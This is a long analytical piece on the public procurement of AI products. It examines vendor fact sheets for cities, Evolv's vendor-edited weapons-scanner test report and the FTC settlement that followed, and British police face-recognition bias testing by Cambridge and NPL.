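Many vendors also don't know the answers, because they build on larger companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and have no access to the original training data. Some interviewees proposed adding standard options for the common models, so that each vendor wouldn't have to explain the same gap. This lack of access explains many of the poor answers on training data, but not the missing test results, because a vendor can test its finished product even if another company made the model.

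Finally, many buyers lack the expertise to judge a full answer. Vendors and officials told the researchers this, and Johnson and colleagues had found city staff unsure whether a reported figure was good or bad. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), based on talks with officials who had used such lists in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, concludes that technical assessments require an AI expert. Agencies often fall back on security certificates such as SOC 2, which doesn't show how well a product performs. Kansas's 2024 criteria also included SOC 2.

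Vendors gain little by writing strong answers if buyers can't tell them from weak ones. An official who wants detail may not have a colleague who can understand it, and other officials don't want it. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that what mattered was whether the product solved the problem, not how it worked.

### Narrower questions

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that vendors' circumstances explain the poor answers better than a flaw in the form does. They are right that better wording can't remove vendors' fear of competitors. But the form's open questions make evasion easy, since a vendor can fill the box without answering. With narrower questions, cities could at least see when a vendor refuses to answer.

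| Subject | An answer from the 39 sheets | A narrower question |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "tens of thousands of images" | Which cities and years do the images come from? |
| Performance | "high accuracy" | How many cases did you test, who chose them, and how many did the system get wrong? |
| Bias | Staff review every output | What share of outputs do reviewers change, and for which groups of people? |

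An official without technical training could see that a vendor had left out the number of test cases, even if they couldn't judge whether 500 was enough. But narrow questions suit some products badly. "How many did the system get wrong?" makes sense for a tool that reads number plates, but less for one that drafts letters, because people disagree about what counts as wrong. The coalition probably kept the questions open because it wanted one form for every kind of AI. It could add short supplements for the most common products.

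### The sheet as the start of a conversation

The researchers' more favourable reading is that a FactSheet helps start a discussion. Vendors and officials both told them that it helped them begin working together, and that better information came later. An official from a large city recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted that the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'", and the two sides kept improving the system together.

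On this reading, even a poor answer has some use, because the buyer can follow it up. One vendor wrote that the conditions in which its system does badly "totally depend on the use case". The buyer can then describe its own use and ask again. When another vendor relies on human review to control bias, the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and how long they spend on each case.

This seems plausible, and it explains why members value a form that experts score so badly. But the evidence comes from the recollections of participants who were already committed to the coalition. The approach also requires a buyer with time, some knowledge and the power to walk away, which small towns often lack. In a competitive tender, a buyer has to treat bidders equally and can't privately coach one towards a better answer. And if the useful information arrives by telephone, residents and losing bidders have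 no record to read.

### The changes that the researchers propose

The coalition has considered awarding vendors a badge. Kuehnert and colleagues advise against basing any quality certificate on FactSheets alone. Otherwise a company could earn the badge by writing well about its product, and buyers might take the badge as proof that someone had tested the software. Kansas legislators treated the federal anti-terrorism designation in much the same way.

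They also suggest that governments tell each other how purchased products have performed. The coalition's 2024 guide already included a plan for agencies to do this in the registry. A city that has run a chatbot for a year knows, for example, how often residents complained, which the vendor is unlikely to put on a fact sheet. But officials may hesitate to criticise a supplier in writing, especially if the supplier could obtain the comments through a records request.

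They advise individual cities to build follow-up questions into the purchase and to combine the sheet with independent audits, pilots or tests. They warn lawmakers that other rules based on companies' own reports may produce equally thin answers, and name the EU's AI Act as one to study. They don't know whether making disclosure compulsory would help. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, raises the same concern about federal purchasing, criticising the budget office's December 2025 memorandum on "unbiased" AI for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

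The invented welfare department could apply the advice to its fraud software. If a bidder reports 90% accuracy in internal testing on its sheet, the department can ask every bidder in writing how many benefit claims it tested, where they came from and how many honest ones the software flagged. It can then attach the replies to the contract. If one bidder answers that it tested 4,200 claims from a single county and flagged 3% of the honest ones, the department can compare that rate with its own results and enforce it, though it still has only the company's word for the test.

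## The edited test report on Evolv's weapons scanners

A buyer who distrusts a vendor's figures, such as the accuracy scores on the city fact sheets, can ask for an outside test. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company that sells walk-through weapons scanners, could offer one. In March 2022 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a report that gave Evolv's scanner 2.84 out of 3. Evolv called this validation by a "fully independent third party". Records later showed that Evolv had paid for the test, drafted the scoring criteria and edited the report.

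The scanner, Evolv Express, searches for hidden weapons, which ZeroEyes' camera software in Kansas can't detect. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects as people walk through, and software classifies each object as a weapon or not. If an object is flagged, a guard sees a picture on a tablet with a box around the spot. Evolv's main selling point was that people could keep their bags on and their pockets full. Customers can raise the sensitivity to catch more weapons, but this causes more false alarms, the same trade-off as with a match threshold in face recognition.

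### How Evolv shaped the test

NCS4 offers vendors an "operational exercise", in which evaluators from the security trade watch a product at a real event and score it against a list of criteria. The centre then publishes a paper to help venue managers decide what to buy. Evolv's exercise took place at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021.

IPVM, a Pennsylvania firm that tests security equipment without taking money from vendors, obtained more than 1,000 pages of records about the exercise. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes a draft agreement naming Evolv as the "sponsor". Two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two luncheons for the centre, at a listed price of $10,000 each. The published report mentioned none of these payments.

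In July 2021 the centre sent Evolv a template for the criteria. Evolv wrote several drafts and delivered the last one the day before the test. In August a director at the centre told Evolv that the list was "a bit on the short side" and that this was "a great time to showcase" features from its demonstrations.

The resulting criteria gave easy tasks as much weight as hard ones. Showing a red icon on the tablet when it had a connection problem counted as much towards the overall score as finding knives, and so did emailing the customer after a detection. The knife criterion covered steel and iron knives more than five inches long and set no minimum detection rate. The centre's requirements for knives were far more extensive when it tested a scanner from a rival, Patriot One.

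The testers also didn't try laptops, tumblers or umbrellas, which were known to set the scanner off. This made the test much less useful to schools, where many pupils carry a laptop every day.

### The short version and the long one

When Evolv received the first draft in December, an executive wrote that the results "appear lower than expected". Over the next three months, Evolv and the centre exchanged at least 14 drafts and produced two reports. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, the public report had 25 pages and the private one, which Evolv controlled, had 52.

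| Subject | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Knives | Part of one average of 2.7 for eight kinds of metal weapon | 1.3 out of 3, with some knives never detected |
| Micro-compact pistols | Part of the same average | 92% detected |
| Evaluators' comments on weapons | Removed | Knife detection "unreliable"; advice to be fully open with customers |

The low knife score was hard to see in the average. If eight scores average 2.7 and one of them is 1.3, the other seven average 2.9. Even if the scanner had scored zero for knives, the average would have been about 2.5, which looks respectable.

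Accounts differ on what share of knives the scanner detected. IPVM gives 53% and NBC Chicago gives 58%, both citing the long report, and neither explains the difference. The method of averaging may be the cause. If testers carried some knives through more often than others, averaging the rates for each knife gives a different result from dividing all detections by all attempts. The 53% figure has better support because IPVM obtained the document and an Evolv co-founder didn't dispute the figure when a reporter asked about it. On either figure, the scanner missed more than two in five knives at one of its highest sensitivity settings.

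NBC Chicago reports that the scanner missed micro-compact pistols on two attempts. Two misses would give a detection rate of 92% if there were about 25 attempts, and a test that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 99%. An evaluator noted that the scanner had found every such pistol before testers added "additional rigors", so the detection rate under the harder conditions was below 92%.

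Evolv also made smaller edits. A vice president changed an early draft's warning that umbrellas and similar objects "will" produce false alerts to say that they "may". The edits also removed an evaluator's remark that the scanner could not detect any non-ferrous metal, such as aluminium or lead. Yet in 2021, according to the BBC, Evolv's chief executive had boasted of having signatures for "all the weapons that are out there".

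The centre did refuse one request. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether the centre could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, but the centre kept it.

### The replies from Evolv and NCS4

Evolv told IPVM it had only commented on the drafts, as was standard practice, and had never asked for changes to the scores. The request about the alarm score is hard to reconcile with that denial. NCS4 said it kept control of the original document and that the evaluators approved any changes to their own comments. It also said such reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". If that is accurate, Evolv had no basis for calling the result third-party validation.

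Evolv's stronger argument, made by its co-founder Anil Chitkara, is that "bad people" who know a system's gaps can exploit them. This is a good reason not to publish which knives get through and at which setting. Even the overall figure would tell a pupil that a knife has a fair chance of passing. But a school that doesn't know the figure may drop other precautions, and Evolv could have kept the weaknesses secret without hiding its payment or calling the test independent.

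### What a buyer could have asked about the report

A school official could have found the problem without engineering knowledge, starting by asking who paid for the test. Payment by the vendor proves little on its own, since laboratories often charge the manufacturer and their results can still be sound if the manufacturer controls nothing else.

The choice of test items matters more. Evolv picked the weapons and set the pass marks, with the centre's encouragement, and a buyer could have asked about this. A school district could have supplied its own list, with the kinds of knives and pistols its staff had confiscated and the laptops and binders its pupils carry.

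A third question is who could change the report after the results were in. Vendors should be able to correct errors, since a tester may have used the wrong setting or misread a manual. An independent tester would keep the finding and print the vendor's objection beside it.

Finally, the buyer should ask whether the published report is complete. Evolv said that customers and prospective customers could read the private version if they signed a confidentiality agreement, so a district that knew about that version could have learned the knife detection figure before buying. But officials who signed could not have discussed the figure at a public board meeting, and parents would have seen only the published score of 2.84.

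In 2024 the BBC reported that Evolv had falsely claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology. A buyer could probably have checked this claim just by writing to the government.

### What the Jefferson County board knew

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, considered the scanners in spring 2023, a few months after IPVM made the long report public. Louisville Public Media's *How a tech company steered JCPS into a multimillion-dollar weapons detection deal* (2023) reconstructs the purchase from the district's emails. For two weeks in March the district's chief of staff, Katy DeFerrari, and a local Evolv sales representative wrote to each other almost daily about the proposal for the school board. DeFerrari asked the sales representative for material on research, costs and "What are we not getting – Limitations".

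On 25 April she told the board that the scanners would let many pupils through quickly, without emptying their backpacks, and would limit pat-downs. She said that Chromebooks, water bottles and umbrellas set the scanners off, but didn't mention that Evolv had paid for and edited the NCS4 report.

Board members could read about that a week later in Louisville Public Media's *JCPS is poised to spend $17 million on AI weapons detection* (2023), which also gave the 53% figure. It reported that Utica, New York, had spent $3.7 million on Evolv's system and then shelved it after a pupil brought in a knife and stabbed someone. Utica's acting superintendent said the scanner had also twice missed a state trooper's pistol. The district replaced the system with metal detectors and X-ray machines for $250,000.

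On 9 May the board voted 5 to 2 to look for a vendor. Chris Kolb, who voted against, asked why staff had left out the criticism and said that learning of it from the press "makes us look very foolish", according to Louisville Public Media's *Jefferson County Board of Education votes to bring in weapons detectors* (2023). The majority had a real problem to solve, since staff had confiscated 34 handguns in 2021–22, up from 16 in the last full school year before the pandemic.

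One supporter, Linda Duncan, was impressed that the number of guns found in Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina fell from 30 to 3 after Evolv's scanners arrived. That drop doesn't show how well the scanners detect guns. Pupils may well have stopped bringing guns because of the scanners, but the number found would also fall if the scanners missed guns that staff used to discover in other ways.

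Before the district wrote its tender, an Evolv salesman had also sent officials links to tenders from Illinois and Tennessee that he said were "designed for our" system. Jefferson County's own specification matched the product even more closely, down to the position of the alarm lights. It asked for a system that could screen about 3,600 people an hour through two lanes and produce an image showing where on the body the suspected weapon was. The requirements that Louisville Public Media published set no minimum share of weapons to be detected and no limit on false alarms. Kansas's 2024 bill also lacked both.

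CTI, a St. Louis firm, offered a competing scanner made by CEIA, which doesn't show where on the person the object is. CTI estimated that its equipment would cost the district about $3 million to own over five years, compared with $17 million to lease Evolv's. CTI's bid scored best on price and worst on conformity with the tender. The district said that CTI had left out required information, that the process was fair and that no company had appealed. The image requirement has a practical justification, because a guard who knows where to look can search one pocket instead of searching the pupil all over. But the district could have given marks for an image instead of requiring one, and still let cheaper products compete on how many weapons they found.

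In July Kolb moved to reject all seven bids, but nobody seconded the motion, according to WDRB, a Louisville television station. The board then voted 5 to 1 for a contract with Johnson Controls, which resells Evolv's system. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS approves $11.7M for AI weapons detection in schools* (2023) reports a price of $11.7 million for two years, with an option to renew for up to three more. Each checkpoint would need three staff: one to pass Chromebooks around the scanner, one to watch the screen and one to search pupils.

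By then members of the public had repeated the main criticisms to the board, so Evolv's claim of independence can't fully explain the award. The board still had no independent figure for how many knives or pistols the scanners would miss. Evolv had demonstrated its scanners at Butler High School that May. The district could have tested them with a set of weapons then, as Kansas could have done with replica guns.

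### The federal complaint

In October 2023, shortly before the first scanners were due in Louisville's schools, Evolv disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was asking about its marketing. According to Louisville Public Media, the company responded that its buyers were "seasoned security professionals" and that many of them ran their own tests.

The FTC filed a complaint and a proposed settlement on 26 November 2024, when, it said, the scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 states. Its first charge was that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims, including that the scanners detected all weapons, ignored harmless objects and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the alleged evidence that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives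 reliably at average settings and had a false alarm rate of up to 50% at higher settings. At a 50% rate, a school with 1,000 unarmed pupils would search 500 of them needlessly every morning.

In its second charge, the FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised the NCS4 report as independent without disclosing that the company had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored the luncheons.

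Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid no fine. Its interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, told the BBC that the inquiry was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the allegation that the scanners missed guns and knives at average settings. Because Evolv settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

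The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the final text of the order, which lets Evolv make claims about detection, accuracy or testing if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The order is narrower than the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) suggested when it wrote that Evolv could not make "any representations" on these subjects and wondered what the company had left to sell. The evidence includes tests that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts. A test that Evolv paid for could qualify, so buyers still have to ask who controlled the test criteria and the text of the report.

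### The right to cancel

The order also required Evolv to let some schools cancel contracts made between April 2022 and June 2023. Districts could not cancel if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had deployed more scanners after some weeks of use. Jefferson County's board approved its contract on 25 July 2023, so it missed the period by less than a month.

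Schools that cancelled owed nothing further but got no refund, because the law the FTC used allows orders about future conduct but not repayment for past deception. One of the five commissioners, Melissa Holyoak, thought that even the right to cancel went beyond what that law allows. Ferguson voted for the right to cancel but considered it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

Evolv (2025) reported that five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled, giving up 24 of the group's 237 scanners, while four others bought more. The company presented these results as a sign of confidence, and for some customers they surely were. But a district that cancelled had to find money for a replacement and wouldn't get back what it had paid, so some dissatisfied districts may have stayed.

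### Satisfied customers and the present position

*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, is the best collection of favourable accounts. An investment fund affiliated with its publisher, Hunterbrook Media, held Evolv shares at the time, so the publisher stood to gain from good news. But the customers quoted give specific details, and a buyer who has tested the scanner as thoroughly as one of them did doesn't need a report from NCS4. Lawrence Fernandez, head of security at a school district in Madera, California, said that Evolv had told him about the scanner's limits. He had police officers walk through it with "every weapon imaginable" and found that small knives could pass on the lighter settings.

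Cera and Koppelman also give figures from Dorchester County, Maryland. Over seven months the scanners there flagged 33,515 of 145,460 scans, or 23%, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. Those weapons might otherwise have reached a classroom, but staff had to deal with about 272 alerts for each one. The figures don't include weapons that got through, because nobody counts those.

In a New York subway trial in 2024, the scanners raised 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, about 4%, according to EFF. Police found twelve knives and no guns. Pupils' laptops and binders may explain much of the difference from Dorchester County's rate, though the sensitivity settings may have differed too. A false alarm rate measured in a subway or a stadium is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a school.

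Jefferson County said after the FTC's action that nothing had changed. It has since put the scanners in all its middle and high schools as part of an $18 million effort. WDRB reports that the scanners do not catch every weapon. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026.

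In June 2026 Evolv's new bag scanner received the same federal anti-terrorism designation as Evolv Express, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). In 2023 Evolv's sales representative had included the Express designation among her answers to Jefferson County parents and board members who wanted proof that the scanners worked. Like ZeroEyes' designation in Kansas, it rests on information the company submitted, not on an independent government test.

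## Police face recognition in Britain: vendor claims against independent tests

Evolv controlled the test that its customers relied on. British police forces have also bought AI based on a vendor's evidence, but outside testers later examined some of the same software, so anyone can compare the two sets of figures. The main tester is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute.

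Police use face recognition in two main ways. For live recognition, they park a van with cameras in a busy street and compare passers-by with a watchlist of people they want to find. For retrospective search, an officer submits an image of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a shop's camera, and the software searches custody photographs for similar faces. NPL has tested the three systems in the table. Police forces and the Home Office bought and checked these systems in different ways.

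| Software | Use | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Corsight | Live recognition by Essex Police since August 2024 | Supplier's evidence at purchase; Cambridge and NPL tests in 2025, after use had begun |
| Cognitec | Retrospective search of the Police National Database | NPL report in 2025, after years of use |
| IDEMIA | New national face-matching service | Home Office test of all bidders during the competition, then an NPL test |

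### What the supplier provided

Essex Police bought its system in the first half of 2024, after a trial the year before. Its contractor, Digital Barriers, supplies software written by Corsight, an Israeli company. Essex had a legal reason to ask about bias before signing, because in 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, partly because that force had not met its public sector equality duty. The duty requires a public body to take reasonable steps to find out how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes.

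Forces record those steps in an equality impact assessment. In *Equality impact assessment* (2026), Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises Essex Police's deployments, lists the force's evidence, beginning with two American tests from 2022 that he marks "Provided by supplier during procurement". He explains that each force had to ask its supplier for whatever independent results existed, because Britain had no agreed standard for live face recognition and, until very recently, no mandatory test. A spokesperson said in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses 'incoherent' facial recognition assessment* that the contract required the company to ensure enough testing to show that the software met the tender specification. Essex thus left it to the vendor to arrange the tests and to report them.

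The most striking claim concerned the test run by NIST, the US standards institute. According to the supplier, Corsight's algorithm had a "bias differential" of 0.0006, the lowest NIST had found. Jennings shows how the supplier reached that number. It took the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly calls a match, for four groups:

- white men, 0.0010
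- Black men, 0.0007
- white women, 0.0005
- Black women, 0.0011

The differential is the highest rate minus the lowest, 0.0011 − 0.0005.

Subtracting one small error rate from another can hide a large ratio between them. An algorithm with false match rates of 0.0001 for one group and 0.0007 for another also has a differential of 0.0006, but it wrongly matches the second group seven times as often. NIST instead publishes the ratio between the groups with the most and the fewest false matches across ages, sexes and regions of origin. When Computer Weekly checked in May 2025, Corsight ranked 22nd with a ratio of 113, and IDEMIA had the best ratio, 5. The journalists found nothing on NIST's website to support either the 0.0006 figure or the claim to first place. Any official could have made the same check for free during the purchase.

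NIST also confirmed to Computer Weekly that the measure Corsight cited is for one-to-one verification, as at a passport gate, whereas a police van compares each passer-by with a whole watchlist. If software makes those comparisons one at a time, a false match rate of 0.0010 and a watchlist of 2,000 would produce at least one wrong match for about 86% of innocent people. Wrong matches in Essex are far rarer than that, so the force must be using a much stricter setting. The supplier's figures are therefore little help in estimating the error rates there.

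The second American test, by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), measured how often software recognised people it should recognise. Corsight scored 99.8%. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch, the privacy group that obtained the assessment, pointed out that the test did not cover bias in false matches, which lead officers to stop the wrong person. When Corsight advertised itself as "#1" based on the result, DHS said it did not know what the claim referred to.

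In an earlier version of the assessment, the force made a more basic mistake by relying on test results for another company's software. It promised to set the match threshold at 0.6 or above because NPL had found equal false positive rates there for software from NEC, which the police in London and South Wales use. Each company's software has its own scoring scale, so a score of 0.6 in NEC's product can't be assumed to mean the same in Corsight's. In any case, Essex used 0.55, which it usually writes as 55, in every deployment.

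Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, called the assessment "clearly inadequate". Corsight called the criticism "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not specify which facts were wrong. It said several bodies, including NIST, had shown its algorithms to be the least biased in the industry.

### The same claim in 2026

Essex removed the NEC threshold from its assessment but kept the NIST claim. The version that Jennings dated February 2026, nine months after Computer Weekly's article, still gives 0.0006 as the lowest differential of any algorithm submitted.

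Kent Police, a neighbouring force, plans to use the same software and to rely on Essex's testing and procedures. Its *Equality impact assessment* (Watkin, 2026) repeats the supplier's four rates and claim to first place almost word for word. The assessment also still cites the NEC threshold of 0.6 as evidence that error rates are equal across ethnic groups, a few pages after a warning that "one algorithm is not the same as the next".

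The Kent document looks like an unfinished draft. Several local consultations have no date, and the feedback beside them comes from Essex. The latest revision is dated 19 June 2026, yet it describes NPL's test as ongoing, three months after NPL published the results. It also reports that the Cambridge study supported the threshold, but doesn't mention that the study found a difference between ethnic groups. It is sensible for forces to share evidence, since repeating a good test in every county would waste money. But Kent copied a vendor's claim along with the useful results, and a reader of its assessment would think that two forces had checked it.

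### The pause

Essex Police paused its use of the system after 26 August 2025 and resumed in April 2026. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. When Computer Weekly asked the force what had prompted the pause, a spokesperson replied that one of two studies had indicated a potential bias (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*).

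Jennings gives another reason. The system had raised three false alerts in nine days that August, after only one in its first year, and he writes that the force paused deployments to analyse them. Both reasons may be true, since the Cambridge result and the false alerts concerned the same software.

The four false alerts show how real watchlists differ from test sets. In October 2024 someone had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. On 18 August 2025 the system accepted a 1.9-kilobyte image that it should have rejected. On 23 August the image was reasonably good, and the score of 55.19 only just passed the threshold. On 26 August the software matched a passer-by with a missing child at a score of 75.46, so even a much higher threshold would not have prevented the alert.

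Essex Police blames poor images for all four. That explanation fits the first two, but Jennings describes the third image as reasonable and the fourth as more than twice the recommended file size. The fourth did, however, show the child in profile, a difficult angle for matching. The force has since raised the minimum size of faces on both the watchlist and the camera feed.

The ICO audited the force with its consent in November 2025, during the pause, and published *Essex Police* (2026) the following March. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the regulator found "reasonable" assurance for live recognition and "high" assurance for retrospective search. These ratings concern compliance with data protection law, such as clear policies and secure handling, so a force could score well and still have software that misses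 half the people it is looking for. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO also told all forces to test routinely for bias, whether from the design, the training data or the make-up of the watchlist. The ICO published a further report in August 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, its audits had found mixed compliance with data protection law among the forces it sampled.

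### The Cambridge study

In February 2025 Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge University tested the force's live face recognition in Chelmsford by having 188 paid actors walk past marked police vans while it was running. The actors varied in age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers knew which of them were on the watchlist, so they could count misses as well as false alerts. Police learn almost nothing about misses from ordinary deployments, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past undetected.

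At the force's threshold of 55, the system found 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, a measure called the true positive identification rate (TPIR). False alerts were extremely rare. The system found men more often than women, and it was significantly more likely to find Black people than people from other ethnic groups. Jennings puts the gap between Black and white participants at about ten people in every hundred.

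Here a wanted Black person was more likely to be caught than a wanted white person, whereas the usual complaint about face recognition is that it confuses Black people with one another. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth quote Bland as saying, "To me, that warrants further investigation." The force could reply that every one of those identifications was correct. That is a reasonable defence of each arrest but not of the pattern, because equally guilty people would face different chances of arrest.

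Six people were misidentified in the study, and four of them were Black, though Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If errors had fallen on participants at random, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. The researchers thought the result unlikely to be due to chance alone. Yet Jennings summarises the study with the line "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification". Six errors are too few to settle whether a disparity exists, but they do not support the claim that there is none.

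### How NPL tests an algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran Corsight's software on video that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test NEC's algorithm. It did not go to Essex or use the Essex force's cameras. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (NPL, 2026) describes the method.

The video came from five real police deployments, three in Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. The crowds included 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. Each was asked to walk past the cameras ten times, which gave 3,988 passes. NPL had a custody-style photograph of each volunteer, taken the same day.

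NPL also had about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. To measure the TPIR, it added the volunteers' photographs to these and searched for the volunteers in the combined list. To measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR), it removed the volunteers' photographs and ran the video again, so any match would be wrong.

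At threshold 55, the software found the volunteers 89% of the time. With their photographs removed from the watchlist, it raised seven false alerts in 3,988 passes, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.17%. The figure usually quoted is 0.017%, or one false alert for every 5,700 people, which NPL calculated for a watchlist of 18,000, about a tenth as long as the one tested. Each face on a list is another chance of a false match, so while errors are rare, false alerts should rise roughly in proportion to the list's length. For a list of 1,800, closer to what Essex uses, the same reasoning gives one false alert for every 57,000 people.

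The long list was a sensible choice, because with a list of 1,800 the testers would probably have seen no false alerts and learned nothing about whom they affect. But the headline rate is based on seven alerts involving just three people.

Essex Police has recorded fewer false alerts than NPL's estimate would predict. By February 2026 its cameras had logged 2,586,230 faces. At NPL's estimated rate of one in 57,000, that would mean about 45 false alerts, but the force had recorded four. The cameras may have counted some people several times. Essex is also mostly white, and NPL saw no false alerts for white volunteers at this threshold.

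### Why one test found 51% and the other 89%

Both figures are for threshold 55, so the threshold doesn't explain the gap. The test conditions probably explain much of it. NPL's volunteers walked on bright summer days past two cameras that together covered the recognition zone. They were told to walk normally but not to look down at a phone, and to avoid bunching into one large group. The Cambridge actors walked past Essex's own vans in February, and the researchers studied the effect of partly hidden faces.

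NPL's results varied with conditions even in good weather. The same software found 93% of volunteers at Piccadilly Circus on one day and 84% in Oxford Street on another. Jennings nevertheless writes that the software "will identify 89% of all persons present" at this setting. NPL told its volunteers how to walk and matched them against photographs taken that day, whereas wanted people may keep their heads down and some custody photographs are years old.

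It's also unclear whether both teams tested the same version of the software. After the Cambridge result, Corsight adjusted its algorithm and told the force that it had reduced the disparity. A third test of the adjusted software in Essex's own vans would show whether the disparity has shrunk.

NPL's figure is the better guide to how good the algorithm is, because it was measured on the same video as NEC's and the two can be compared. For estimating how many wanted people a force's vans will find, the Cambridge figure deserves more weight.

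### Why the findings on bias differ

The Cambridge and NPL teams both found that the software recognised Black men best. Cambridge called the difference statistically significant, but NPL did not. Essex Police has relied on NPL's wording to describe its setting as equitable.

In NPL's test, the software recognised Black men 94.3% of the time and white men 86.5%, a gap of nearly eight points. NPL then tested whether the rates for all six combinations of sex and ethnicity varied more than chance would produce, and concluded that they did not. Four of the six groups had similar results, so a test across all of them can miss a gap between the other two. Taken alone, the gap between Black men and white men is about three times its standard error, which would normally count as statistically significant. Picking out the two extremes after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, but the gap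 is still hard to dismiss as noise.

More Black volunteers attended the Piccadilly Circus session, where the software did best with everybody, so some of their advantage may also have come from the place and the light. Groups have less room to differ when software finds nearly nine people in ten than when it finds five in ten.

The false alerts raise a different problem. The table gives NPL's results with the full list of 180,000.

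| Threshold | Listed people found (TPIR) | False alerts | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences between groups are statistically significant. At 55 they are not, but the pattern is the same, with fewer alerts. NPL acknowledges that seven alerts are too few to reveal a difference, so the result at 55 is weak evidence either way. The results at lower thresholds make it likely that some difference remains.

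That difference may still be small enough to tolerate. NPL calls an algorithm equitable if any significant difference between groups has negligible consequences in practice. Its benchmark comes from the College of Policing, which sets national police guidance, and is that fewer than one person in 1,000 should trigger a false alert. Black women had the most false alerts. At threshold 55, on a list of 2,300 faces, their measured rate works out at roughly one in 9,400. At threshold 50, on a list of 18,000, it is about one in 375, which fails the benchmark, and NPL called that combination not equitable.

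### The choice of threshold

The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55. Lowering it would find more wanted people, and in NPL's data it would narrow the gap in detection rates between Black and white men from nearly eight points at 55 to between four and five at 40. But at 40 the false positive rate on the long list rises above 10% for Black women, against 0.24% for white women, so no single threshold minimises both gaps.

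Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, about the threshold. He advised against setting it above 55, because the force would miss dangerous offenders, and against setting it below 50 unless the need was exceptional. The threshold could drop to 51, but he thought a 1.7% gain in identifications was not necessarily worth a 0.23% rise in false alarms.

Those two numbers match NPL's results for the list of 180,000, which is nearly 80 times as long as Essex's. On a list of 2,300, the lower threshold would add about one false alert for every 34,000 faces. Between April and July 2026 Essex scanned about 353,000 faces and received 173 alerts, all correct, according to the company's figures in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At NPL's rates, a threshold of 51 would have found about three more wanted people over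 those months and produced about ten false alerts. Taylor's advice still holds after this correction, but it depends on the 89% figure. If the vans find only half the people on the list, a lower threshold might help more.

Members of Essex Police's data ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either result and suggested bringing Cambridge and NPL together to explain why the results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). The force's account of what it did next, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), lists talks with the supplier, the committee, Taylor and the national police lead, but no meeting between Cambridge and NPL.

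Essex kept the threshold at 55. In its April 2026 procedure, Essex Police (2026) also set a ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 faces, in line with the College of Policing. That limit would have allowed 353 false alerts over the 353,000 faces, twice the number of correct ones. The software does far better than that, so the next contract could require something like one in 20,000 without excluding a good product.

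The force has promised quarterly reviews of alerts and police action by age, sex and ethnicity. It reports that its past results show no disparity. However, it does not normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so nobody can tell whether the software finds some groups more readily than others. If 30% of alerts concerned Black people, that might be because of who was on the watchlist, who was in the crowd or how the algorithm performed.

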